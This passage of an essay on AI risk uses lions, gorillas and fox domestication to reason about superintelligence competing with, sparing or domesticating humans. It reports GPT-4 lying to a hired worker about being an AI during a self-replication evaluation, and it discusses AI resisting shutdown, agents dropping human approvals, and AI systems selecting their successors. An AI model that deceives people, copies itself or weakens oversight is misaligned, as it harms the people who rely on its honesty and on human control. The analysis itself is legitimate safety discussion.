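These counts are rough. The IUCN warns of "enormous uncertainty" and infers the trend from the area where lions live rather than by comparing counts. That area shrank by about 36% between 2002 and 2023, and the IUCN assumes that lion numbers fell in proportion. Part of the measured shrinkage reflects better knowledge of where lions are. Estimates also differ on how much of their former land lions still occupy, and *Unsustainable anthropogenic mortality threatens the long-term viability of lion populations in Mozambique* puts it at about 6%. On either figure, lions have lost more than nine-tenths of their land.

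An IUCN assessment quoted in Mongabay's *West African lion listed as Critically Endangered* (2015) named three main causes of the lions' decline: habitat conversion, hunting that depletes their prey, and revenge for real or supposed attacks. Farmers plough savanna to grow crops. Hunters who set wire snares for antelope want meat to eat or sell and may never see a lion, but the lions that lived on those antelope go hungry, and some get caught in the snares themselves. *Long‐term data reveal fitness costs of anthropogenic prey depletion* describes such places as "empty ecosystems", where the plants survive but the large plant-eaters have gone.

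People who kill lions in revenge do intend to kill them. *Retaliatory killing negatively affects African lion (Panthera leo) male coalitions*, a study from northern Tanzania, describes how this usually happens. As the rural population grows, fields and villages replace wild land and block the routes that animals used. Lions then meet more cattle and more people, and families that lose livestock or relatives kill lions in return. These families want safety for themselves and their herds, and would have little reason to pursue lions that stayed away.

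Some people want lions dead. Trophy hunters pay to shoot them, and traders sell their body parts. Rações (2026), in *Tráfico de partes de leões pode ser “ameaça existencial” à espécie*, reports that this trade could become an existential threat to lions in Africa. But trophy hunters need lion populations to last, and *Anthropogenic edge effects and aging errors by hunters can affect the sustainability* describes hunting as a widespread conservation strategy in Africa, though critics consider it immoral and often badly run. Governments have also tried to exterminate lions. French officials in nineteenth-century Algeria paid bounties for them, and North Africa has no wild lions left.

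The loss is hard to divide exactly among these causes because each makes the others worse. All of them operate in Uganda, where the wildlife minister said in November 2026 that lion numbers had fallen from an estimated 373 in 2020 to 291 between 2022 and 2025, according to allAfrica's *Uganda Launches Taskforce to Reverse Decline in Lion Population* (2026). He blamed encroachment on habitat, poisoning, revenge for lost livestock and illegal trade. Lost habitat cannot be the whole explanation, since an analysis that the IUCN cites found lions at less than half of what the land could support in two-thirds of the sites it covered. But ploughing, grazing and snaring would probably have removed most lions even if nobody had wanted to kill them. The lion case therefore requires only a superintelligence that wants something people are using, whether or not it hates them.

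### The mathematics of competition

Ecologists have a simple model of how one species can push out another without any hostility. Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra worked it out separately in the 1920s. Suppose that a weaker species has *W* members and a stronger one has *S*, and that both depend on some of the same food or space. Their numbers then change over time like this:

*dW/dt = rW(1 − (W + aS)/K)*

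*dS/dt = qS(1 − (S + bW)/M)*

The left side of each equation is the rate at which that species' population is growing or shrinking. The letters *r* and *q* are how fast each species grows when it has plenty of room. The carrying capacities, *K* and *M*, are the numbers each species could sustain if it had the place to itself. The competition is described by *a*, the effect of the stronger species on the weaker one, and *b*, the effect of the weaker on the stronger. If *a* is 0.5, two extra members of the stronger species hold back the weaker one as much as one extra member of its own kind would.

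Both species persist if each can still increase when it is rare and the other is at its capacity. For the weaker species, *aM* must be less than *K*, and for the stronger one, *bK* must be less than *M*. When both capacities are 1, *a* and *b* must both be below 1. Each species then limits its own growth more than the other's, which usually happens when they use partly different resources.

If both capacities are 1 and both effects are 0.5, growth stops when *W* + 0.5*S* = 1 and *S* + 0.5*W* = 1, so both species settle at two-thirds. Each has a third fewer members than it would have alone, but neither is in danger.

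Now suppose the stronger species' effect on the weaker one rises to 1.5 while the reverse effect stays at 0.5. The weaker species starts at its full capacity of 1, with only a few of the stronger species around. The pressure on the stronger species is only 0.5, so it multiplies. Once it approaches 1, the bracket in the weaker species' equation is about 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 even when hardly any of the weaker species are left, so the weaker species keeps declining. The stronger species ends at 1 and the weaker at zero, even though the weaker species was there first and in large numbers.

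A head start does help when both effects are above 1, because neither species can then invade a place the other already fills. The species that starts with larger numbers usually wins.

The weaker species can also die out without any change in how much each individual competitor harms it. In the earlier example with effects of 0.5 in both directions, the two species lived side by side. If the stronger one's capacity rises from 1 to 4, *aM* becomes 2, which is more than *K*, and the weaker species dies out. This is closer to what happened to lions. Farming allowed the same land to feed many more people, and their combined effect could become too much for lions even if each farmer had done them no more harm than a forager did.

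The model omits the shooting and poisoning, which add to the losses from competition. It also has no term for either species' intentions, and the weaker species can disappear even if neither intends it.

### What AI and humans would compete for

AI systems run on electricity. Their data centres take up land and often use water for cooling, and their chips require metals, silicon and factories. People have other uses for all of these. For now, this competition mostly affects electricity bills, prices and planning disputes. The worry is about a system whose demand keeps growing, since there is no obvious point at which more computing stops being useful. *On Eating the Sun* takes this to its limit, citing the physicist Seth Lloyd's result that a computer's energy, most of which is locked up in its mass, limits how many calculations it can make per second. The Sun contains the vast majority of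 the mass within four light-years of Earth. It would therefore be useful to a system that maximised its computing, and in the model that system's carrying capacity would be enormous.

Nobody knows whether such engineering is possible, and the model fits AI badly in several other ways.

Machines and people need different things. A machine does not eat, and it could work in a desert or in orbit, where few people want to live, which should reduce its effect on us. But this difference can also leave people without a protection that lions have. Lions and people both need breathable air, drinkable water and a tolerable climate, so when people look after these for themselves, they also preserve them for lions. A machine that needed none of them would not have this reason to keep the planet habitable.

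At present AI and people also support each other. People build the power stations and chip factories that AI needs, and AI does work that people want done. An ecologist would give the two effects a minus sign, because each party raises the other's capacity. This support lasts only while each is useful to the other. People stopped needing most of their horses, for example, once engines could do the work.

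People, unlike lions, also have legal property rights. Farmers never had to buy land from lions, but anyone who wants a power station has to pay its owner or break the law. These rights give people a protection that no animal had, as long as courts can enforce their judgments against whoever is using the AI, and eventually against the AI itself. Even then, a rich enough buyer could legally displace people by paying more for land and electricity than they can afford.

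Finally, *a* and *b* are fixed in the equations, but a species that understands what it is doing can decide to do less harm. People have done this for lions in some places by setting up reserves.

### Fences, contraceptives and culls

Conservation has probably saved lions from dying out in India, South Africa, and west and southern central Africa, according to a March 2025 IUCN statement quoted in Down To Earth's *‘Largely depleted’*. The statement accompanied the first Green Status assessment for lions, which gave them a score of 30% on a measure of how near a species is to full recovery. Ewaso Lions adds that without continued conservation, lions would probably be Critically Endangered within two decades.

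South Africa has gone furthest in managing its lions. *Home Range and Movement Patterns of Reintroduced White Lions* lists only three historical populations that survived there: about 1,700 lions in Kruger National Park, about 125 in the South African part of the Kgalagadi park, and fewer than 50 around Mapungubwe. People have brought lions back to many other places, often to small fenced reserves. A fence keeps lions away from cattle and keeps many poachers and herders out, but it also blocks the movements that used to regulate lion populations. Young males can't leave to find unrelated females. *Considerations on effort, precision and accuracy for long‐term monitoring of African lions* reports that small, isolated populations tend to become inbred, less resistant to disease, and too large. The prey can't leave either, so lions may eat so many that the herds fail to recover, which ecologists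 call a predator pit.

Managers then have to control breeding and numbers, which lions' movement over long distances used to regulate. They drug lions and move them by truck or plane between reserves so that unrelated animals can breed. They give lionesses hormone implants that prevent conception for a year or more. When no other reserve has space, they sometimes kill healthy lions. A manager may do all of this out of concern for lions as a species, but it would be hard to call a cull good for the lions it kills.

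Tourists, hunters, governments and charities pay for most lion protection. Charities may also help run a park. Mongabay's *Uganda and NGO to co-manage sector of national park home to* (October 2026) reported that the New York-based Wildlife Conservation Society had signed a ten-year agreement to help manage the Ishasha sector of Queen Elizabeth National Park, known for its tree-climbing lions. People who live beside a reserve often bear part of the burden of protection by losing cattle.

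### The dispute over fencing

Conservationists disagree about whether fences are worth it. In *Conserving large carnivores*, Packer, Loveridge and colleagues (2013) compared lion densities and trends at 42 sites in 11 African countries. Lion populations in fenced reserves were much closer to the density the land could support. They estimated that keeping a fenced reserve at 80% of that density would cost about $500 per square kilometre a year, while keeping an unfenced reserve at 50% would cost more than $2,000. They projected that nearly half of the unfenced populations might come close to extinction within 20 to 40 years.

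Creel, Becker and colleagues (2013) replied in *Conserving large populations of lions* that density is the wrong measure, because a crowded reserve with 20 lions does less for the species than a sparse one with 2,000. In the projection, a population persisted if it stayed above 10% of its carrying capacity, and in 10 of the 17 fenced reserves that threshold was five lions or fewer. By this standard, 29 lions spread over ten fenced reserves could count as ten successes, while 640 lions in Tanzania's Selous Game Reserve would count as a failure.

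The fenced reserves also differed from the unfenced ones in size, spending and management. The typical fenced reserve was one-eleventh the size of the typical unfenced one and spent 7.6 times as much per square kilometre. During the study period, managers brought lions from elsewhere into 56% of the fenced populations and none of the unfenced ones. In fenced reserves smaller than 1,000 square kilometres, lion populations averaged 154% of the estimated carrying capacity. When Creel and colleagues excluded populations above capacity and controlled for spending, they detected no effect of fencing on lion density. They also calculated that each dollar conserved many more lions in unfenced reserves.

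The two cost calculations are compatible because they measure different things. Packer and colleagues calculated the cost of filling a reserve with lions, while their critics calculated how many lions there were per dollar already spent. A huge, cheap reserve does very well on the second measure even if its lions are disappearing, so lions per dollar does not show whether they will still be there in 40 years.

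Later figures support part of each argument. IUCN's *Panthera leo* (2016) combined counts from 23 unfenced populations in 11 countries and found a 62% decline between 1993 and 2014, roughly the kind of collapse that the fencing study had warned about. But it also reports that six unfenced reserves in Botswana, Namibia and Zimbabwe lost only about 11% of their lions, and links this smaller loss to the region's sparse human population, with 2.5 people per square kilometre in Namibia and 3.4 in Botswana. Even there, lion numbers fell by 46% in part of the Okavango and rose substantially in two smaller populations. Lions seem to manage without a fence where few people live nearby, and fencing is an expensive substitute for low human density elsewhere.

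### Mountain gorillas under guard

Russell wrote that gorillas have no future beyond what humans allow them, and people have done an unusual amount to protect mountain gorillas. In *Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas*, Robbins, Gray and colleagues (2011) studied a population confined to 450 square kilometres of forest on the borders of Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. As many as 820 people per square kilometre live around the forest. Poaching and habitat loss reduced the population from 275 gorillas in the early 1970s to 254 in 1981, but it had risen to 380 by 2003.

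The study compared two kinds of protection in the same forest. Rangers patrolled all of it and removed more than 1,500 snares a year. Some gorilla groups also received "extreme" conservation, to use the study's term. People had accustomed these groups to being near humans, so guards could stay with them all day and vets could treat their snare wounds and lung infections. Between 1967 and 2008 these groups grew by 4.1% a year, fast enough to double in about 17 years. The groups that only had patrols shrank by 0.7% a year.

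Chance and differences in food supply explained little of the gap. Robbins and colleagues attribute up to 40% of it to the vets, assuming that every treated gorilla would otherwise have died, and most of the rest to the guards. People still killed 26 of the guarded gorillas during the study, and militias shot 15 of these.

The forest had more than 50 field staff per 100 square kilometres, over 20 times the world average and at least one for every two gorillas. Much of the money came from tourists, who brought Rwanda's park service about $8 million in 2008.

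Mountain gorillas have continued to recover. Counts in 2015 and 2018 put the world total at 1,063, according to the International Gorilla Conservation Programme (IGCP, 2025). In *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (Xinhua, 2026), a Ugandan official said that preliminary results from a new census showed a further rise. He gave part of the credit to sharing tourist revenue with nearby communities, which have come to see the gorillas less as a threat and more as a source of income.

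Eastern lowland gorillas, also known as Grauer's gorillas, live further west in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and have done much worse than mountain gorillas, which belong to the same species. Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026) reports that Grauer's gorillas have declined by roughly 60% in about 20 years, to fewer than 7,000. The two groups fared differently because of how people behaved around them, including how much fighting, mining and protection there was, and not because mountain gorillas were cleverer or better at defending themselves. The assessment also found that the mountain gorillas' gains could quickly be reversed without continued protection.

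Even the fortunate mountain gorillas live under conditions that people set. *Heterogeneity in patterns of helminth infections across populations of mountain gorillas* notes that they all live inside protected areas, with very little room to spread because so many people live outside. Tourists visit them every day and can infect them with human diseases. Although a gorilla can charge a visitor, it cannot object to the whole arrangement, in which people decide where the boundary runs and which groups have guards.

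The protectors must also be willing to act against other members of their own species. Most people have never wanted to harm a gorilla, but their goodwill alone does not remove the snares that other people set. Similarly, if there were many AI systems and only some cared about humans, those that did would need enough power to restrain the others.

### Whether a superintelligence would leave us a small share

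The existence of reserves offers a modest hope that a superintelligence might take nearly everything and still leave people a little. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, argues against this hope in *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). He imagines a superintelligence surrounding the Sun with a Dyson shell, a structure of collectors that captures its light. Earth receives only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of that light, so the superintelligence would lose very little light by leaving a gap for us.

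Yudkowsky answers with the example of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, whose fortune he gives as $170 billion. The same fraction of that fortune is $77.18, and Arnault will not send you that much just because he can spare it. A low cost is no reason to pay for something you don't want. Yudkowsky also doesn't think people could buy the sunlight, since they would have nothing to offer that was worth the price.

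He is right that someone with a large fortune will not necessarily give any of it away. But Arnault has a reason for refusing that might not apply to the superintelligence. If he sent $77.18 to everyone who asked, he would run out after 2.2 billion people, about a quarter of the world's population, whereas humanity would be making only one request. Rich people also give money away when they care about something. After the fire at Notre-Dame in 2019, Arnault's family and company pledged €200 million to rebuild the cathedral.

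A reader who replied under the essay accepts that superintelligences that don't care about people will not spare them any sunlight. The disagreement is about whether they would care at all, and very little caring would be enough. A superintelligence would spare the sunlight if human survival mattered more to it than whatever else it could do with 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sun's light. Companies train AI systems on human writing, which is full of concern for others, and then train them further to be considerate. It would not be very surprising if a trace of that concern survived even in an otherwise badly misaligned system.

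An AI system with a trace of concern might still care about something that only resembles human welfare, such as people saying that they are content. It might find ways to produce that with fewer resources than it takes to keep eight billion people alive. Its goals might also give people no weight, in which case it would not use even a small amount of resources for their sake.

Other replies rely on how much room there is elsewhere. The asteroid belt has plenty of material and sunlight, so a superintelligence might not need to use Earth. However, the share we would be asking it to give up depends on the resource. Earth gets a minute fraction of the Sun's light but holds about half the mass of the four rocky planets, so a system that needed rock and metal would give up much more by leaving it alone. Anything built here would also begin with Earth's power stations, mines and factories, and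 sparing people at that stage could slow construction considerably. The figure of 4.5 parts in ten billion, Earth's share of sunlight, describes what the system would give up once the shell around the Sun is nearly finished, when people might already be gone.

Another suggestion is that a superintelligence would find life on Earth interesting enough to preserve. Curiosity helped save the gorillas, since researchers were among the first to want them protected. But a superintelligence would not need all eight billion people to satisfy its curiosity. A few thousand, or good records of us, might be enough.

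People have been more generous to lions than Yudkowsky's comparison suggests. Lions still live on about 1% of Earth's land, a far larger share than the share of sunlight we would need. Some of that is land nobody has yet found worth farming, so the figure overstates the generosity. In the rest, lions survive because enough people like them and can afford to protect them, though most of that effort began after lions had lost most of their range. These people want lions to exist, which is compatible with moving, sterilising and shooting particular ones. A superintelligence that cared about humanity in the same way could keep our species going indefinitely while deciding where we lived and how many children we had.

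## Domestication and taming

Lions in a fenced reserve are still wild. Managers decide where they live and sometimes which of them breed, but nobody is trying to make them friendlier. By contrast, people changed the nature of dogs, cattle and sheep. Some writers think AI developers are doing something similar to their systems. If so, the dog may be a better comparison than the lion for predicting how AI will behave.

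### Tame lions and domesticated dogs

Taming accustoms one animal to people during its lifetime, while domestication changes a lineage over generations by controlling which of its members reproduce. Joy and George Adamson raised the lioness Elsa by hand in Kenya from 1956, and she stayed friendly towards them after they released her. Her three cubs did not inherit this tameness. Dogs, by contrast, are friendly partly because people spent thousands of years keeping the puppies of dogs they liked and killing or driving off dogs that bit them.

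Biologists have not always distinguished domestication from taming. One older definition of domestication included the effects of an animal's own experiences. A newer definition, preferred in *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a scientific opinion on animals farmed for fur, covers only changes in populations under selection. Experience affects every captive animal, so it can't distinguish the domesticated ones from the rest.

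An animal can be tame without being domesticated, or domesticated without being tame. People have used Asian elephants for work for thousands of years, mostly catching wild ones and taming them. A mustang on the American plains descends from domesticated horses but will run from anyone who comes near.

### Lion cubs, chimpanzees and golden retrievers

On the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2023, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, compared AI training to raising a wild animal, a comparison she had heard on a podcast about art. People can raise a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee and try to steer it in the right direction, and it may be cute and charming, but "fundamentally it's alien from you", and however well they raise it, it could tear their faces off as an adult. She mentioned chimpanzees that had lived in people's homes for years, gone to the grocery store and charmed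 the neighbours, then one day took fright and killed the person who had been like a parent to them. In the best-known American case, in 2009, a chimpanzee called Travis, who had lived in a Connecticut house since infancy, mauled and blinded his owner's friend, who survived.

Cotra thinks a chimpanzee or lion cub probably has much the same idea as we do of what an object is and how things fall. She expects AI systems to share even more of our concepts, since they learn from our words. But she worries that these systems could have impulses and motives that we neither share nor understand.

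A lion cub has such impulses because selection favoured them in its ancestors. It is harder to say where an AI system would get them, because a neural network starts out as random numbers and has no ancestors in this sense. The comparison works best if learning from text corresponds to ancestry and the later training in good behaviour corresponds to upbringing. But then the system's "ancestry" is human writing, which is much less alien than a lion's ancestry, and the developer controls both stages.

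In the same conversation, Cotra says that producing an AI system feels "much more like breeding or raising" an animal than like writing the code for Google Maps. Breeding and raising are different processes, however, and the lion cub illustrates only raising. Cotra leans slightly towards seeing training as a faster version of evolution rather than a slower version of human learning, though she isn't sure. She also points out that evolution changes a genome, which builds a brain that then learns for itself, whereas training changes the network directly. Whatever a network learns in training therefore passes to every copy of it, as if all of Elsa's descendants had been born remembering the Adamsons. This makes the line between taming and domestication much less sharp for AI than for animals.

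Some critics of the chimpanzee analogy would replace the chimpanzee with a golden retriever. Its defenders reply that the retriever is the more cherry-picked example, because people have domesticated only a tiny minority of species, each of which took a long time to domesticate and is still not entirely safe. The critics answer that developers constantly push AI systems towards the behaviour they want, whereas nobody breeds chimpanzees for good behaviour.

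The critics are right that the retriever is closer to AI in how people produced it, but it is misleading in another way because it is an established breed. People have bred retrievers for more than a century and lived with dogs for well over ten thousand years, so anyone who takes a retriever puppy home has a good idea of what it will be like as an adult. Nobody has comparable experience with an AI system more capable than any before it. An animal from a breeding programme that had only just begun would be a fairer comparison than the lion or the retriever.

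### The breeder's equation

Breeders can estimate in advance how much one round of selection will change a population. The standard formula, the breeder's equation, is:

*R = h²S*

*S*, the selection differential, is how far the chosen parents' average exceeds the whole population's. *h²*, the heritability, is the share of the variation between animals that comes from genetic effects parents reliably pass on. (The square is part of the traditional symbol, so nothing needs to be squared.) *R*, the response, is how far the next generation's average exceeds the present one's.

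Suppose a breeder scores foxes for tameness and they average 3 points. The foxes she allows to breed average 5, so *S* is 2. If the heritability is 0.35, the response is 0.35 × 2 = 0.7, and the next generation should average 3.7. The offspring keep only about a third of their parents' advantage because the rest came from things that foxes don't pass on, such as a gentle keeper or a quiet morning before the test. If *S* and the heritability stay the same, the average will reach 6.5 after five generations.

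The equation also shows why taming alone never produces domestication. If foxes differed in tameness only because people had handled some more than others, the heritability would be zero, and every generation would start again at 3, however tame its parents were.

### The Siberian fox experiment

The figure of 0.35 comes from the most famous experiment on domestication, which Dmitry Belyaev began in Novosibirsk in 1959. Belyaev was a Soviet geneticist who had lost a post in 1948 for defending orthodox genetics. He wanted to test whether selecting animals for tameness alone would also produce the floppy ears, patchy coats and curled tails that many domestic animals share. *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut 1999) describes the first forty years. Lyudmila Trut worked on the experiment from the start and led it after Belyaev.

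Belyaev started with 30 male foxes and 100 vixens, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. The researchers did not train the foxes, because they wanted any change to come from breeding. Most of the animals spent their lives in cages and met people only briefly. An experimenter offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it, once a month from the age of one month to six or seven months. When the foxes matured, the researchers sorted them into three classes. Foxes in the lowest class fled or bit, those in the middle class let people handle them but showed no friendliness, and those in the highest class wagged their tails and whined. In later years, typically no more than 4 or 5% of the males and about 20% of the females bred.

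Selection this strict can act very quickly. If tameness scores follow a bell curve, the top 5% of males average about 2.1 standard deviations (a measure of how spread out the scores are) above the mean, and the top 20% of females about 1.4. Offspring get half their genes from each parent, so *S* is the average of the two, about 1.7. Trut reports that about 35% of the variation in how defensively foxes reacted to the experimenter was genetic. If that figure also holds for tameness, the response is about 0.6 standard deviations a generation. Ten generations at that rate would make the average fox tamer than practically any of the founders, but the rate changes as selection uses up some of the variation.

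By the sixth generation some pups were so friendly that the researchers had to add a higher class, the "domesticated elite". These foxes whimpered for attention and sniffed and licked people as dogs do. They made up 2% of that generation, 18% of the tenth, 35% of the twentieth, and 70 to 80% by 1999, after 30 to 35 generations. Trut says in *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations* that the share was still about 70% in 2017, after 58 generations, but that the tame foxes have become even friendlier.

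To check that the difference was genetic, Trut moved embryos between tame vixens and vixens from a line the team had bred for aggression. The pups' coat colours showed which were transplants. Pups behaved like their genetic mothers rather than like the vixens that had carried and raised them. In one aggressive vixen's litter, the tame pups could barely walk but already rushed to the cage door, wagging their tails, whenever a person stood nearby. The vixen growled, picked them up by the neck and threw them back into the nest.

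Breeding also seems to have made the foxes easier to tame, so that a little friendly contact had a large effect on them. Ordinary fox pups begin to show fear of unfamiliar things at about six weeks, but pups from the tame line did so at nine weeks or later, which gave them more time to form bonds with people.

### What the foxes were before 1959

Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019) argue in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* that Belyaev's foxes were not wild, contrary to the common account that he turned wild foxes into something like dogs within ten generations. Their ancestors came from fur farms on Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where breeders had opened the first fox farm in 1887. Most captive foxes at that time refused to breed, and females often ate their young, so the farm populations descended from the few that coped with captivity. A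 promoter of the fur trade, photographed in 1922 with one of his foxes in his arms, supplied 65 pairs in 1928 to start fox farming in Russia.

Genetic evidence supports this history. In one DNA study, all 24 experimental foxes carried maternal lineages from Canada. Later work described by the University of Illinois found that the Novosibirsk foxes do not differ meaningfully in origin from other farmed foxes. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL* adds that the foxes changed so fast in the first ten generations that selection probably acted on genetic differences the founders already had.

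Trut had already disclosed in 1999 that the founders were farmed foxes and tamer than wild ones. The criticism is more damaging to Belyaev's theory about ears and tails, because several of the traits he credited to selection for tameness had already appeared on the Canadian farms. White patches were more common in the selected foxes than in unselected ones (12% against 1%), but ears that stayed floppy for longer were rare in both (0.23% and 0.17%). Lord and colleagues argue that even large differences could have arisen by chance, because so few foxes founded the population. A small study of skulls, *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, likewise found that farmed foxes differed more from wild foxes than the selected farmed foxes differed from the unselected ones.

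Other biologists accept the point about origins but still think domestic animals share a typical set of traits. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* argues that the critics' criteria are so strict that they exclude features found in nearly all domesticated animals. Lord, Larson and Karlsson reply in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* that the data are still insufficient to show that such a set exists.

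Behaviour matters much more than ears for the comparison with AI, and the critics agree that the tame foxes have inherited real differences in how they develop socially. There is also some evidence from red junglefowl, the wild ancestor of the chicken. *Selection for tameness alters play-like behaviour in red junglefowl* reports that selecting the birds for tameness changed their play in the same direction as domestication did.

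The criticism does change how long domestication seems to take. Ten generations were enough for foxes that had already spent seventy years on farms. When Belyaev's institute tried to domesticate wild-caught river otters, only 8 out of 50 contributed to the next generation, and the researchers eventually gave up. The fox experiment therefore offers little support for a forecast that people could quickly breed the danger out of a truly wild animal, such as a lion. AI developers may have an easier starting point, because a model that has learned from human writing can already imitate kind and helpful people, though it can also imitate cruel ones. Belyaev's institute also used the same methods to breed aggressive foxes, which Trut compared to the hound guarding the gates of Hades.

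### Whether people are breeding AI

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that AI development resembles domestication more than evolution in the wild. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* presents their case as a reply to Russell's gorilla problem. Like LeCun, they think the drive to dominate comes from evolution, but specifically from blind natural selection. Dogs have also undergone selection, but most are gentle because breeders kept aggressive ones from reproducing.

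In this argument, an animal is domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. AI systems clearly meet this definition, because people, rather than competition in the wild, determine which systems are developed and released. Customers mostly want accurate, friendly systems, and companies hurry to change a chatbot that encourages someone to kill himself.

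The argument allows for exceptions. Breeders made some dogs aggressive on purpose, and an army could do the same with robots by letting them fight for the right to reproduce. Domestication is also incomplete in animals. Cattle still kick and struggle when they are in danger, even after thousands of years of breeding. On this view, developers should aim for AI systems with no wish at all to preserve themselves, more like the cow in Douglas Adams's *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, which comes to the table and recommends parts of its own body to the diners.

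AI systems have an advantage in that they don't start with a cow's instincts. But if Russell is right that staying switched on helps with almost any objective, a system could resist being switched off without such instincts, so developers would have to do more than avoid instilling them.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks natural selection may already be shaping AI. Human Progress quotes his view that "competitive pressures among corporations and militaries" will make AI systems selfish and lead them to seek dominance. In evolutionary theory, a selfish trait is one that helps its bearer to be copied at the expense of others, so a system could be selfish in this sense without having feelings about itself.

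For example, several companies might sell AI agents that ask a person for approval before important steps. If one company removed most of the approvals, its agents would finish sooner and customers would start to switch. The other companies would have to do the same or lose business. After a few years, most agents in use would act without asking, though perhaps no company wanted this for the whole industry.

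Boudry and Friederich can correctly reply that people still chose every one of those agents, but the history of dogs suggests that this isn't enough to give people control over the result. Breeders of English bulldogs decided which dogs would mate, yet none of them controlled what happened to the breed. They competed to produce the flat faces that won at shows, and many bulldogs now struggle to breathe. No breeder wanted that, but one who had selected for longer muzzles would have won fewer prizes.

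So the two sides disagree more about which traits competition will make people choose than about whether people choose. Boudry and Friederich's optimism seems justified for traits that customers can usually notice, since they will take their money elsewhere if an agent deletes their files or insults them. Hendrycks has the stronger case where a trait benefits the buyer and harms someone else, as with a weapon or a system that is very good at persuading people to spend money. Neither kind of selection does much about traits that buyers can't see. Human Progress quotes Darwin's remark that man "can act only on external and visible characters", and good behaviour in a test may not reveal a system's aims.

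The breeder's equation can be adapted to AI when a developer tests several versions of a model and copies the best one. The one change is that the copy inherits all of its parent's real advantage. Some of the best version's score was luck, though, so if luck accounts for 40% of the variation in scores, a version that scored 10 points above average is probably only about 6 points better than average. The comparison with breeding is loose because most training calculates how a small change in each connection would have affected the result and adjusts the connections to match, rather than choosing between finished versions.

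### When AI systems help to choose their successors

The case for calling AI domesticated depends on people doing the choosing, but they already delegate much of it. In a common method of training language models, people judge a small sample of answers, and developers use those judgements to train a second model, which scores the rest. In her 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra imagined a person checking perhaps one plan in 10,000. Similarly, if Trut had scored a few foxes herself and trained an assistant to score the others, the assistant's mistakes would have affected the breed as much as her own preferences.

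In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra says that the safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all involve delegating more to AI systems as the systems improve. In her view, checking everything the systems produce slows the work down, but if people stop checking, they may be giving the systems the power to take over.

One hopeful version of the plan is to make a moderately superhuman system trustworthy and let it work out how to make the next one trustworthy, and so on. Cotra's main worry about this plan in 2023 was speed, because it works much better if each system has months to study its successor than if one system replaces another within days. The fox experiment illustrates another problem. If the tame foxes had chosen which pups would breed, the experiment would have continued in the right direction only as long as the foxes wanted what Trut wanted. Even a small difference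 between the first choosers' aims and hers would have affected every later generation.

For now, people at the leading companies decide whether to train a bigger model and whether to release it. These decisions are important, but they could give people less control if AI systems wrote the training data, designed the tests and summarised the results. A person who approves a new model based on its predecessor's report has roughly as much control over AI as a cat's owner who can keep the kittens or give them away, but didn't choose their father because the cat did.

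An animal that escapes and breeds outside human control is feral, and AI systems could become feral by copying themselves without permission. The Alignment Research Center's evaluation team, which later became METR, tested an early version of GPT-4 for some of the skills this would take. A person carried out the steps that the model proposed for renting a cloud computer and running a copy of itself there, and corrected the model's mistakes. At one point the model hired a human worker to solve a test meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was an AI, the model falsely claimed to have poor eyesight. GPT-4 needed too much help to spread by itself, but models have become far more capable since.

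Several of the tame foxes escaped from the farm for days, but all of them came back, probably because they could not have survived in the wild. An AI system is under a similar constraint while only a few companies own the computers that can run it. However, that constraint depends on who controls the computers, not on the system's character.

### If AI domesticated people

The comparison can also cast AI as the domesticator and humans as the animals. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* uses "domesticating" humans to mean such things as manipulating their preferences or restricting their autonomy. It proposes to test whether an AI can both care for weaker agents and use them for its own ends, as a shepherd protects a flock but also culls it. The test would also examine whether the AI can reflect on the ethics of doing so.

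In the biological sense, most of this would be taming, because an AI would be changing what people wanted during their own lives. To domesticate them, it would also have to influence which people had children over many generations. Foxes breed at a year old, so ten generations took about ten years, but ten human generations take at least two centuries. A superintelligence that wanted docile people would have little reason to wait that long when it could persuade living people or bring up their children.

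Domestication might come sooner under another definition. Lord and colleagues count a population as domesticated if it generally depends on an environment that humans have modified, whether or not anyone controls its breeding. By the same standard, people would be domesticated once they could not survive without farms, hospitals and power grids run by AI. They could become this dependent gradually and by choice, as they adopted each new convenience. Some biologists think the domestication of wolves began in much the same way, when wolves moved into a new niche around human camps before anyone set out to breed them.

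Samuel Butler expected people to be fairly comfortable as the machines' horses and dogs. Later, in the 1980s, Claude Shannon, who created information theory, told an interviewer that he could imagine people one day being to robots what dogs are to people, and that he was on the robots' side. Writers credit Marvin Minsky, one of the first AI researchers, with the grimmer thought that we might be lucky if machines kept us as pets, which treats being a pet as one of the better outcomes available without welcoming it.

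A house dog gets regular meals, medical care and protection from predators, but its owner decides where it goes, whom it mates with and often whether it mates at all. Dogs have done well as a species, with hundreds of millions alive compared with only a few hundred thousand wolves. But a species can be numerous while its members suffer, as billions of broiler chickens do. No dog agreed to this arrangement, and a dog can't easily leave if its owner becomes cruel or loses interest.

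People might still accept such a life if it made them happy, and many would probably find it better than the lives they have now. If the AI had shaped what they wanted, though, their happiness would be weaker evidence that the life was good. Adams's cow is content to be eaten, but most readers share the horror of the diner who refuses to order it. Making someone want something also doesn't ensure that they will get it. People bred the Siberian foxes to crave human company, yet most of the foxes have spent their lives in cages with only brief human visits.

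## When the weaker party steers the stronger

A house dog can't choose its owner, but it can usually get a walk by whining at the door. Some people hope that humans could steer a superintelligence in a similar way, without being its equals. Babies, parasites and politicians also get more capable parties to do things for them. How much any of these cases should reassure us depends on whether the weaker party chooses what happens, whether it can correct the stronger one, and whether the arrangement would survive a much wider gap in ability.

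### Hinton's mother and baby

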